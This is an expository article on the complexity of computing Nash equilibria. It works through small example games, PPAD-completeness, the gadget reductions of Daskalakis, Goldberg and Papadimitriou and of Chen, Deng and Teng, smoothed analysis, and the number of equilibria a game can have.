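# Computing strategic equilibria in games: methods, hardness and the role of game structure

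## What is an equilibrium, and what does computing one involve?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Economists use it to study auctions and markets, and biologists use it to study competition among animals. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. Mathematicians have designed algorithms for finding one since the 1960s, but no known algorithm is fast on every game. There is strong evidence from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how long they take to solve, that no such algorithm exists.

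Economists who fit a model of strategic behaviour to data have to solve the same game repeatedly with different parameters, as McKelvey and McLennan (1996) point out in *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*. Economists also use equilibrium to describe where behaviour settles, and if no computer can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, it is hard to see how a crowd of bidders or drivers would. Daskalakis and Leyton-Brown, in *Equilibrium Computation in Normal Form Games*, quote Kamal Jain's version of this concern: "If your laptop can't find the equilibrium, then neither can the market." Jain's slogan may not rule out equilibrium in real markets, though, because the games played there may be easy to solve.

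### Players, actions and payoffs

A finite game has a set of players, each with a finite list of actions. All players choose at the same time, without seeing the others' choices. Every combination of actions gives each player a number, called a payoff, and each player prefers a higher payoff. The most direct way to write down such a game is a payoff table, or normal form, which lists every player's payoff for every combination of actions. Finite games described in other ways, including those with several moves, can be converted to this form.

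Here is a small game for two players. One picks a row and the other picks a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 6 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 1 |

The game comes from von Stengel's textbook chapter *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic and Extensive Form* (2011), and lecturers and programmers have reused it since.

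A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the others are doing. The row player's best response to right is row 3, which pays 6. The column player's best response to row 3 is left, which pays 3, while right pays 1. A player's regret is how much they could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. At row 2 and right, the row player gets 5 but could get 6 by switching to row 3, a regret of 1. The column player gets 6, the highest payoff available to them against row 2, so their regret is 0.

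A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, at which every player's regret is zero. Of the six cells, only row 1 with left is an equilibrium. In each of the others, at least one player could gain 1 or more by switching strategies.

### Mixed strategies

Some games have no such cell. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. Players can instead randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its support is the set of actions with positive probability. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. If both players in matching pennies toss a fair coin, each wins half the time whatever the other does, so neither can gain by switching.

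The players randomise independently, so the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the separate probabilities. Write s for a profile (one mixed strategy for each player), sⱼ(aⱼ) for the probability that player j plays action aⱼ, and uᵢ(a) for player i's payoff at the combination a. Player i's expected payoff is then

uᵢ(s) = Σₐ uᵢ(a) · Πⱼ sⱼ(aⱼ),

and player i's regret is

max over actions b of uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s),

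where s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else. The maximum runs over single actions only. That is enough, because a mixture pays a weighted average of what its actions pay, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

The same observation implies that a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every action in its support is a best response, a test that nearly every algorithm in the field relies on. *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic Form I* (Oyama, 2016) proves this as follows. Let u be the highest payoff that any single action earns against the opponent. The player's regret is the sum, over all actions, of the action's probability times its shortfall from u. No term is negative, so the strategy has zero regret, and is therefore a best response, only if every action with positive probability has zero shortfall.

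Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. His proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and does not give a practical method for finding an equilibrium.

### Three equilibria, by arithmetic

The 3-by-2 game has two more equilibria besides row 1 with left, and both involve randomising.

In one of them the row player plays the three rows with probabilities (4/5, 1/5, 0) and the column player plays left and right with probabilities (2/3, 1/3). Against that column strategy the rows pay:

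- row 1: 3 · 2/3 + 3 · 1/3 = 3
- row 2: 2 · 2/3 + 5 · 1/3 = 3
- row 3: 0 · 2/3 + 6 · 1/3 = 2

Rows 1 and 2 tie for best, and the row player uses only those two. For the column player, left gives 3 · 4/5 + 2 · 1/5 = 14/5 and right gives 2 · 4/5 + 6 · 1/5 = 14/5. These also tie, so both players pass the test.

The other has row probabilities (0, 1/3, 2/3) and column probabilities (1/3, 2/3). Now the rows pay:

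- row 1: 3 · 1/3 + 3 · 2/3 = 3
- row 2: 2 · 1/3 + 5 · 2/3 = 4
- row 3: 0 · 1/3 + 6 · 2/3 = 4

The column player's expected payoff is 2 · 1/3 + 3 · 2/3 = 8/3 from left and 6 · 1/3 + 1 · 2/3 = 8/3 from right, so again every action in use is a best response.

The game has no other equilibria. *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic Form II* (Oyama, 2016) reproduces von Stengel's derivation of exactly these three, and the documentation for QuantEcon's *vertex_enumeration*, a software routine that computes equilibria, lists the same three.

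In the mixed equilibria, each player's probabilities solve an equation about the other player's payoffs. The row player's probabilities, 4/5 and 1/5, make the column player indifferent between left and right. The row player has no reason to prefer them, since rows 1 and 2 give the row player the same expected payoff and any other mixture of the two would do as well.

### Checking is easy, finding is not

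Each of those checks took ten multiplications, and no check of this game needs more than twelve, one for each number in the table. If two players have 20 actions each, the table has 800 numbers, so checking a proposed equilibrium takes at most 800 multiplications, which a computer does in a small fraction of a second.

Finding an equilibrium without a hint is harder. There are infinitely many mixed strategies, so they can't all be tried. One method is to start at any profile and let the players take turns switching to a best response. From row 2 and right, the row player moves to row 3, the column player switches to left, and the row player moves to row 1, which gives an equilibrium. But this method would never have found the two mixed equilibria, and in matching pennies it cycles forever. Another method is to search for a profile at which the squares of all the possible gains from deviating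 sum to zero. McKelvey and McLennan place this among the methods that do not converge from every starting point.

Searching for the supports looks more promising. Suppose we know that the row player uses rows 1 and 2 and the column player uses both columns. If p is the probability of row 1, the column player is indifferent between the columns when 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 6(1 − p), which gives p = 4/5. So in a two-player game the hard part is finding the supports; the rest is solving linear equations and inequalities. The 3-by-2 game has 7 possible supports for the row player and 3 for the column player, which makes 21 pairs. In games without certain coincidental ties, the two supports at an equilibrium have the same size, so there are fewer pairs to check. Even so, by Oyama's formula, there are about 138 billion equal-size pairs when each player has 20 actions, and about 10²⁹ when each has 50.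 There are better methods than checking every pair, but every known method is still impractical on the worst games.

### One equilibrium, all of them, the best, or nearly one

"Solving a game" can mean several different tasks, and their difficulty differs a good deal.

The least demanding exact task is to find one equilibrium. McKelvey and McLennan call this a sample equilibrium and treat the choice between finding one and finding all as the most important factor in picking a method. When payoffs tie, a game can have infinitely many equilibria. With two players, it is still possible to find them all, because they always form a finite collection of flat-sided shapes, and listing the corners describes the whole set.

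To find the best equilibrium, someone must first decide what "best" means. In the 3-by-2 game, the row player's expected payoffs at the three equilibria, in the order above, are 3, 3 and 4, and the column player's are 3, 2.8 and about 2.67. The column player prefers the first equilibrium and the row player prefers the last, which also has the largest total expected payoff. An algorithm that returns a sample equilibrium may return any of the three.

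The remaining task is to compute an approximate equilibrium. An ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is a profile at which no player's regret exceeds ε, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every profile is therefore a 1-approximate equilibrium, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. Dividing the payoffs of the 3-by-2 game by 6 brings them into this range, and row 2 with right, where the larger regret was 1, becomes a 1/6-approximate equilibrium.

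Approximation is sometimes unavoidable. Nash gave a three-player game whose only equilibria have irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions. Daskalakis and Leyton-Brown observe that even for two players, software using ordinary rounded decimals finds only approximate equilibria, with ε around 10⁻¹⁶.

A strategy profile with small regret can still be far from any exact equilibrium. In the profile of row 2 with right, the row player chooses row 2 with certainty, but no exact equilibrium of that game gives row 2 a probability above 1/3. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) contains a starker example, in which every player has one strategy that always gives a payoff of 1/2 + δ and another that always gives 1/2. If everybody plays the worse strategy, each player's regret is only δ, which can be arbitrarily small, yet in the only exact equilibrium everybody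 plays the better one. Low regret may be enough for predicting whether players have much reason to change strategies, but it can be badly misleading for predicting what they will do.

### What counts as fast

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's speed by how its number of steps grows with the length n of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and this is nearly always what "fast" means in this field. In exponential time, the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

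NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names is simple, but nobody knows how to find such a list much faster than by trying every group.

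Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B, along with a fast way to turn B's solution back into one for A. Rescaling payoffs is a simple example. It doesn't change a game's equilibria, so an algorithm that accepts only payoffs between 0 and 1 can be used to solve every game. If A reduces to B and B has a fast algorithm, so does A. Hardness proofs use the equivalent fact that if A has no fast algorithm, B has none either. Tens of thousands of problems, including the Facebook friends problem, reduce to one another in this way and are the hardest in NP. They are called NP-complete. Either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. The question of which is true, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026.

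Most researchers expect that none of these problems can be solved in polynomial time, but how much more time they need is less clear than it used to be. Many results relied on the assumption that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a logical formula, takes fully exponential time in the number of variables. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI published an algorithm in October 2026 that refutes this assumption, though its running time is still far above any polynomial.

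### The length of the table

Running time here is relative to the length of the input, and for games that length can itself be an obstacle. A payoff table lists one payoff per player for each combination of actions. Two players with 1,000 actions each need two million numbers, which a computer can handle easily. But 20 players with only two actions each have 2²⁰ combinations, so the table needs 20 · 2²⁰ = 20,971,520 payoffs. With 30 players it needs more than 32 billion.

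An algorithm can therefore run in time polynomial in the length of the table, which is the usual measure, and still take time exponential in the number of players, because it has to read the table. For many games with many players, the full table is also much longer than necessary. If each of 20 shopkeepers chooses between two prices, and each one's profit depends only on their own price and the prices of two neighbours, then eight numbers per shopkeeper describe the game completely, while the full table contains over a million per shopkeeper.

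## Why is it hard to find an equilibrium that must exist?

Long payoff tables are one obstacle, but even with two players, every known method takes exponential time on some games. When no fast algorithm is known for a problem, computer scientists usually try to prove it NP-complete. That is almost certainly impossible here, because Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

If finding an equilibrium were NP-complete, we could reduce to it the problem of finding a large group of Facebook users who are all friends with each other. One fast procedure would turn any friendship network into a game, and another would turn any equilibrium of that game into either such a group or the answer "none". Every game has an equilibrium, so even a network with no such group would produce a game that has one. Anyone who had that equilibrium could use it to convince a sceptic that the group does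 not exist. The sceptic would rebuild the game from the network, check the equilibrium, and translate it back to get "none", all in polynomial time.

If every "no" answer to the friends problem had a short proof that is easy to check, so would every "no" answer to any other NP problem, because every problem in NP reduces to the friends problem. This would mean that NP = coNP. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) reports that complexity theorists consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP. A list of 300 mutual friends is a short proof that such a group exists, but nobody knows what a short proof that no such group exists would look like in general.

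The argument relies on the facts that an equilibrium always exists and that a proposed equilibrium is easy to check. Existence alone would not be enough, because a shortest tour through a list of cities always exists too, and finding it is NP-hard. But as Goldberg points out, there is no obvious quick way to check that a given tour is the shortest.

Problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check form a class called TFNP, which includes finding an equilibrium and factoring a whole number. No problem in TFNP, including finding an equilibrium, has been proved to be the hardest in the class. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, attributes this to solutions existing for different reasons, such as number theory for factorisations and topology for equilibria. In the early 1990s Christos Papadimitriou proposed sorting the problems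 by the kind of argument that proves a solution exists. Finding an equilibrium fits the class PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs".

### Following a path to its end

PPAD is based on a simple fact about finite diagrams of points and arrows. If every point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, the arrows form separate paths and loops, and any path that has a start must also have an end.

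In a small example, arrows connect the eight strings of three bits. One path runs 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, and another runs 010 → 111. The remaining strings, 001 and 100, point to each other. Given the start 000, the task is to find any other string where a path starts or ends. The correct answers are 110, 010 and 111. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is always even. Excluding 000 leaves an odd number of answers, so there is always at least one.

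With eight strings the task is trivial. The real problem, called END-OF-LINE, has 2ⁿ strings of n bits each, too many to list, so the input is two circuits, which are in effect short, fast programs. One computes a candidate successor S(x) for any string x, and the other a candidate predecessor P(x). An arrow leads from x to y only if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. It is therefore easy to find any string's neighbours and to check a proposed answer, but following the path from the start can take an exponential number of steps.

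PPAD is the class of search problems that always have a solution and reduce to END-OF-LINE in polynomial time. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if END-OF-LINE also reduces to it. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

### From a game to a path

Placing equilibria in PPAD requires turning a game into a diagram of this kind. The conversion uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used. By this theorem, if a continuous function maps a solid shape without holes or dents, such as a filled triangle or a cube, into itself, at least one point stays where it is.

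For a game, the points are the profiles of mixed strategies. Nash's function moves probability towards actions that would pay more. If gⱼ is what a player would gain by switching to action j, counting losses as zero, the function replaces the probability xⱼ of that action by

(xⱼ + gⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ gₖ).

Suppose the players in the 3-by-2 game choose row 2 and right. The row player gets 5, but would get 6 from row 3 and only 3 from row 1, so the gains for rows 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 1. The function changes the row probabilities from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1/2, 1/2). It leaves the column probabilities unchanged because the column player has nothing to gain by switching.

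At an equilibrium all gains are zero, so the function leaves every probability unchanged. Conversely, any point that the function leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. A player's expected payoff is an average over the actions played with positive probability, so at least one of those actions has a payoff no higher than the average and therefore zero gain. If another of the player's actions had a positive gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the probability of the zero-gain action would shrink, so the point would change.

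Next, we replace the continuous function with a colouring. We take a triangle whose points have three coordinates that add up to 1, and cut it into many small triangles. We colour each corner of a small triangle by a coordinate that the function decreases there, using red for the first, green for the second and blue for the third. At the corner (1, 0, 0) of the big triangle, only the first coordinate can decrease, so that corner is red. Likewise, (0, 1, 0) is green and (0, 0, 1) is blue. The side between the red and green corners has no blue, because the third coordinate is zero there and cannot decrease.

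Sperner's lemma (1928) guarantees that any colouring with these properties includes a small triangle with all three colours. The function decreases each of the three coordinates somewhere on that triangle. If the triangle is small enough, no coordinate can increase by much anywhere on it. Because the coordinates must add up to 1, none can decrease by much either, so the function barely moves any point of the triangle.

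The proof of Sperner's lemma follows a path through the small triangles. Treat each small triangle as a room, and each edge with one red and one green end as a door. A room with all three colours has exactly one door. A room with only red and green corners, and at least one of each, has two doors. Every other room has none. The side of the big triangle between the red and green corners has an odd number of doors, which can be reduced to a single entrance by adding triangles along the outside. Someone who walks in and always leaves a room by its other door can never return to an earlier room or get back outside, so the walk must end in a room with one door, which has all three colours. Always keeping red on the same side of the walker gives each door a direction, and the result is an instance of END-OF-LINE.

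The method used for the triangle also works in the higher dimensions that games require. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, work out the details for any fixed number of players. They build circuits whose size is polynomial in the length of the payoff table and the number of digits of accuracy. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is therefore in PPAD even when ε is exponentially small. For two players, finding an exact equilibrium is also in PPAD.

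### Making probabilities do arithmetic

So far this shows only that finding an equilibrium is no harder than END-OF-LINE, and it could still be much easier. Showing that it is just as hard means encoding an arbitrary pair of circuits in a game's payoff table, and it is not obvious how to do that with a plain list of numbers. Daskalakis and colleagues found a way in three steps.

The hardness proof first turns END-OF-LINE into a fixed-point problem on a cube. It divides the cube into tiny cubes and gives each a small push in one of four directions: forward along the first axis, forward along the second, forward along the third, or backward along all three at once. Nearly everywhere the push is backward. A thin thread follows the arrows of the END-OF-LINE diagram through the cube, and each tiny cube around the thread has one of the three forward pushes. Pushes can cancel only where all four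 kinds meet. Along the thread, the forward pushes separate it from the backward ones, so all four meet only where a thread starts or ends, apart from the known start. The cube has three dimensions so that the thread can pass over itself without touching.

The second step builds a game that computes this function. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 represents a number between 0 and 1. Three players' probabilities are the coordinates of a point in the cube. The other players form gadgets, small groups whose payoffs force one player's probability to equal the result of an operation on other players' probabilities.

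The addition gadget has two input players A and B, an output player C and a helper. A, B and C play 1 with probabilities a, b and c, respectively. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Payoff from playing 0 | Payoff from playing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | how many of A and B play 1 | 1 if C plays 1, otherwise 0 |
| C | 1 if the helper plays 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if the helper plays 0, otherwise 0 |

The helper's expected payoff is a + b from playing 0 and c from playing 1. C just wants to differ from the helper.

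Suppose that c is greater than a + b at an equilibrium. Then the helper strictly prefers 1 and plays it with certainty. C wants to differ from the helper, so it plays 0 and c is zero. This is a contradiction, because a + b is at least zero. Suppose instead that c is less than both a + b and 1. Then the helper plays 0 with certainty, so C plays 1 and c equals 1, another contradiction. So c = min(a + b, 1). For example, if A plays 1 with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.4, then C plays 1 with probability 0.7 in every equilibrium. The helper must then play 0 and 1 with equal probability, since otherwise C would not be willing to mix.

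This argument doesn't depend on the payoffs of A and B, so A and B can be outputs of other gadgets, and C can be an input to further ones. Changing the payoff the helper gets for playing 0 gives other operations. For example, if that payoff is 1 when A and B both play 1 and 0 otherwise, the gadget computes the product ab. The gadgets also tolerate error. If every action played with positive probability has an expected payoff within ε of the best action's, the addition gadget's output is within ε of the correct value.

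To run the circuit that determines the push, the game has to extract the binary digits of the coordinates, which requires comparing numbers. A comparison gadget gives a definite answer when its inputs differ but can output anything when they are equal, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that no gadget of this kind can avoid the problem. They therefore compute the push at 41 × 41 × 41 = 68,921 closely spaced points around the point of interest and take the average. At most 5,043 of those computations can go wrong, too few to make the pushes seem to cancel where they do not.

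Finally, the game adds the average push to the original point and feeds the result back to the three players who hold the coordinates. These players can be in equilibrium only if the average push is zero or close to it, which means the point is next to an end of a thread.

The third step replaces the many players with a few. The game so far is a graphical game, in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others. The construction divides these small players into groups and has one large player act for each group. A large player's action is to choose one small player from its group and an action for that small player. To stop large players from favouring some of their small players, the construction pairs the large players off in a version of matching pennies with very high stakes, which forces each to choose among its group almost evenly. The original payoffs then determine how each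 large player divides its choices between actions 0 and 1 for each small player. The earliest version of the proof needed four large players, and the published version needs three.

### Two players

The two-player problem looked easier because a two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions. In early versions of their work, Daskalakis and colleagues conjectured that it could be solved in polynomial time. Within months, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that it is PPAD-complete as well. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) gives the full proof and strengthens the result.

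Payoffs that depend on two inputs at once make the two-player case difficult. For example, a multiplication helper is rewarded when A and B both play 1. A large player that acts for both A and B picks only one of them at a time, so the reward can never occur. A, B and the helper therefore need three different large players. But the hardness proof can be done with only addition, subtraction, comparison and multiplication by constants, without products of two variables. For these operations the payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each input, so two large players can act for all the small ones.

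Chen and colleagues use what they call a generalized circuit instead of graphical games. It consists of K nodes, each holding a number between 0 and about 1/K, and gates that relate them. There are nine types of gate: set a constant, multiply by a constant, copy, add, subtract, compare, AND, OR and NOT. Each node is the output of at most one gate. An ε-approximate solution assigns a number to every node so that each gate's rule holds to within ε.

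Unlike an ordinary circuit, a generalized circuit may contain loops, which allow it to express a fixed point. If one gate sets v to c − w and another copies v into w, the only exact solution is v = w = c/2. No order of evaluation produces this answer, because each value depends on the other.

In the corresponding two-player game, each node has a pair of rows and a pair of columns. The underlying game is again high-stakes matching pennies, in which the row player wins 2K³ from the column player if both choose the same node. This forces each player to put probability of about 1/K on each node's pair. A node's value is the probability that the row player chooses the first row in its pair. Each gate adds payoffs between 0 and 1, which are too small to significantly change the nearly even spread over nodes.

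For an addition gate with inputs v₁ and v₂ and output v, the column player's payoff from v's first column exceeds the payoff from its second by x[v₁] + x[v₂] − x[v], where x[v] is the number held by v. The row player wants to match the column player, playing v's first row against the first column and its second row against the second. If x[v] is too large, the column player uses only the second column and the row player only the second row, so x[v] must be zero, which is a contradiction. If x[v] is too small, both players use only their first option, so x[v] must be at its maximum of about 1/K, which is also a contradiction. This is the earlier gadget with the column player as the helper.

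The strengthened result extends hardness to less accurate equilibria. The cube construction packs exponentially many cells into three dimensions, so each cell is exponentially small, and the proof does not apply to equilibria that are accurate only to, say, three decimal places. Chen and colleagues replace the cube with a grid that has about n/3 dimensions and only eight points along each side. The grid still has 8 to the power n/3, or 2ⁿ, points, but neighbouring points are now far apart. They use it to prove that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions each is PPAD-complete even when ε is as large as 1/nᶜ, for any fixed c > 0. No algorithm for this problem can therefore run in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. The answer is different for an error that stays fixed as n grows, and it took another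 decade to find.

### Three players and irrational numbers

The gadgets can also be used to build a game with three or more players that, like Nash's example, has only irrational equilibria. Suppose a player V plays 1 with probability x. One gadget copies x, another multiplies x by the copy to get x², and a third compares x² with 1/2, outputting 0 if x² is greater and 1 if it is smaller. V is itself the output of this comparison. If x² were above 1/2, V would have to play 0, making x² zero. If x² were below 1/2, V would have to play 1, making x² one. Both are contradictions, so x² must be 1/2 and x must be √½, about 0.7071. Daskalakis and colleagues extend this to any polynomial that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 by building a game in which one player's equilibrium probabilities are exactly the polynomial's roots between 0 and 1.

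The example relies on the multiplication gadget, which a two-player game cannot reproduce. In a two-player game, each player's expected payoff is linear in the other's probabilities, so only linear conditions remain once the supports are known. With three players, each player's expected payoff involves products of the other two players' probabilities.

For three or more players, the PPAD results are about approximate equilibria. Exact equilibria belong to FIXP, a class Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced for problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for FIXP, and Roughgarden describes it as apparently strictly harder than anything in PPAD. Etessami and Yannakakis also showed that if the function may not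 multiply or divide variables by each other, the class shrinks to PPAD. Going from two players to three thus roughly corresponds to going from linear to nonlinear equations. The difference between approximate and exact equilibria matters in practice because, as in the earlier examples, a profile with small regret can be far from every exact equilibrium.

### How good is the evidence that PPAD is hard?

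PPAD-completeness means that finding an equilibrium is as hard as END-OF-LINE, but it doesn't prove that END-OF-LINE is hard. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, partly because researchers have found only a handful of PPAD-complete problems but thousands of NP-complete ones. His main argument for hardness is that END-OF-LINE allows arbitrary circuits, which nobody knows how to analyse quickly.

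The problem is provably hard for an algorithm that can run the two circuits but not look inside them. An opponent can invent the diagram as the algorithm explores it, answering each question about a string with neighbours that have not come up before. After any number of questions much smaller than 2ⁿ, the algorithm has seen only disconnected pieces of path. The opponent can still join these in many ways, so the end could be almost anywhere. The algorithm therefore needs a number of questions proportional to 2ⁿ. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved a similar exponential bound for fixed points in 1989. These results rule out every fast method that treats the function as a black box, and Daskalakis and colleagues remark that all known algorithms for Brouwer's problem treat it that way. The results do not rule out a faster algorithm that reads the circuits.

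Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved another unconditional result, this one about communication. If two players each know only their own payoffs, then to reach even an approximate equilibrium they must exchange a number of bits that grows as a power of the number of actions. This rules out any simple process of mutual adjustment that always settles down within a few rounds, which bears directly on whether a market could find an equilibrium. As Roughgarden makes clear, however, the result is not evidence about PPAD. The players could send each other their whole payoff tables with polynomial communication, and the hard part would then be the computation.

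The best evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. Roughgarden lists a series of papers that prove it is hard if certain strong cryptographic assumptions hold. In one of these constructions, by Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen, every point on the path has a kind of signature. A scrambled program checks the signature and, if it is valid, produces the next point with a new signature. Anyone can follow the path one step at a time, but jumping ahead requires forging a signature. A fast algorithm for equilibria would find the end of the path and break the scheme. This is stronger evidence than a record of failed attempts to find such an algorithm, since it ties equilibria to problems that many people have tried to break for other reasons. But it is only as good as the assumptions, which are much stronger than P ≠ NP.

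### Hard games and ordinary games

These hardness results concern the worst case. The games in the proofs add thousands of tiny payoffs to high-stakes matching pennies, arranged to simulate a circuit. Economists would not write down such a game, so it is fair to ask why its difficulty should matter to anyone who studies auctions.

This objection has a famous precedent. The simplex algorithm, the standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, takes exponential time on specially built inputs but is fast on practical ones. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the gap with smoothed analysis, which adds a little random noise to the numbers in any input, even the worst, and measures the average running time. They proved that this average is polynomial for a version of the simplex algorithm, because small random changes to the slow inputs usually make them fast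 to solve. Many researchers expected the same result for finding equilibria in two-player games, especially since Bárány, Vempala and Vetta had shown that equilibria are easy to find when payoffs are random.

Chen and colleagues showed that adding small random noise to the payoffs almost certainly does not make equilibria easy to find. If some algorithm were fast on noisy games, we could take any game, add noise of size at most σ to every payoff, and solve the noisy game exactly. The noise changes no expected payoff by more than σ, so nobody's regret in the original game would exceed 2σ. With 2σ = 1/nᶜ, this would be a fast randomised way to find approximate equilibria with error 1/nᶜ, a PPAD-complete problem. So unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm, hard games remain hard under noise that shrinks as a power of n.

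The objection still has some force, because adding noise to a strange game gives another strange game, and the theorem implies little about games near an ordinary one. A more useful reply is that games that look simple can also be hard. Finding an equilibrium is still PPAD-complete when every payoff is 0 or 1, and also when nearly all entries in the payoff tables are zero. An economist studying a particular family of games therefore can't assume that it is easy just because the payoffs are tidy. But the family may well have structure that the hard games lack, and no general theorem can settle whether it does.

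Daskalakis and colleagues defend worst-case results with the idea behind Jain's slogan that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. Nash's theorem made equilibrium attractive as a prediction because it covers every game. Games whose equilibria are hard to compute therefore weaken the case for equilibrium as a general prediction, even if the textbook cases are easy.

### PPAD, P and NP in late 2026

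Nobody has proved that PPAD is hard, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Solutions to problems in PPAD are easy to check, so if P were equal to NP, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm. A proof that PPAD is hard would therefore show that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved.

A proof that P differs from NP would show that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but the problems in PPAD could still be easy. Reducing an NP-complete problem to finding an equilibrium would close this gap, but the argument about the friendship network rules that out unless NP = coNP. Hubáček and colleagues came closer for the wider class TFNP. They proved, with some technical conditions, that if some NP problem is hard on average and not just in the worst case, then some TFNP problem is also hard on average. As Roughgarden presents it, their result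 does not extend to PPAD, where the case for hardness still rests on stronger assumptions from cryptography.

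## How much harder is it to find all equilibria, or the best one?

PPAD-completeness is about finding any one equilibrium. Finding all of them is harder because there can be too many to write down.

In a game where two players each choose one of n actions, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, there are exactly 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, one for each non-empty set of actions. In the equilibrium for a set of k actions, both players choose evenly among them. Each action in the set then has an expected payoff of 1/k and every other action has 0, so neither player can gain by switching. No other equilibria exist because an action that the opponent never plays pays 0, which is never a best response here. Both players must therefore use the same set of actions, and those actions have equal expected payoffs only if the opponent chooses evenly among them.

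With 10 actions the game has 1,023 equilibria. With 50 actions the payoff table has 5,000 numbers, but there are about 10¹⁵ equilibria, and a computer printing a billion a second would need 13 days to list them all. The difficulty comes from the number of equilibria, so it does not depend on any unproved assumption about P, NP or PPAD.

Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured in the 1990s that an n-by-n game without coincidental ties has at most 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012) recounts how von Stengel refuted this in 1999 with a 6-by-6 game that has 75 equilibria, 12 more than conjectured, and with larger games whose number of equilibria grows roughly like 2.4ⁿ. The conjecture does hold for games up to 5-by-5. That last case was settled by Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2024), who proved in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of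 Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* that the maximum is 31. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) extends the search to games with a fixed number of rows and a growing number of columns.

With more players, the number of equilibria can exceed the number of entries in the payoff table, even when everyone has just two actions. McKelvey and McLennan proved that five two-action players can have 44 isolated equilibria in which everybody randomises, and that ten can have 1,334,961, although the table for ten players has only 10,240 entries. These counts equal the number of ways to rearrange five or ten items so that none stays in its original position.

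A game without coincidental ties has an odd number of equilibria. If a search has found an even number, it has missed at least one, but finding an odd number does not show that the search is complete.

### Who needs more than one equilibrium

Many people want information about the whole set of equilibria, even when it is too large to read through. A forecaster who computes one equilibrium can't rule out that the players will settle on another. In the 3-by-2 game from earlier, for example, the row player always chooses row 1 in one equilibrium and never does in another. An economist who estimates payoffs from observed behaviour has a similar problem. If the players were at one equilibrium and the software returns a different one, the true payoffs will seem to fit the data badly.

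People who write the rules of a game, such as auction designers, have the clearest need to find all equilibria or the best one. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) argue in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that a single equilibrium is far from satisfactory for these designers, who want to know the most desirable equilibrium their rules allow, whether there are worse ones, and whether there is only one.

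Gilboa and Zemel (1989) concede in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* that these computations may not matter where equilibrium only describes a steady state, as in biology, because nobody there has to compute anything. The computations do matter if the players negotiate an equilibrium or a third party recommends one.

### An equilibrium that exists only if a formula has a solution

Finding an equilibrium is almost certainly not NP-complete, because one always exists. This obstacle to NP-completeness disappears when we ask for an equilibrium with a particular property, such as a total payoff of at least 10, because there may not be one. Gilboa and Zemel proved that several questions of this kind are NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to them. Their proof reduces the problem of finding a group of mutual friends in a network to these questions.

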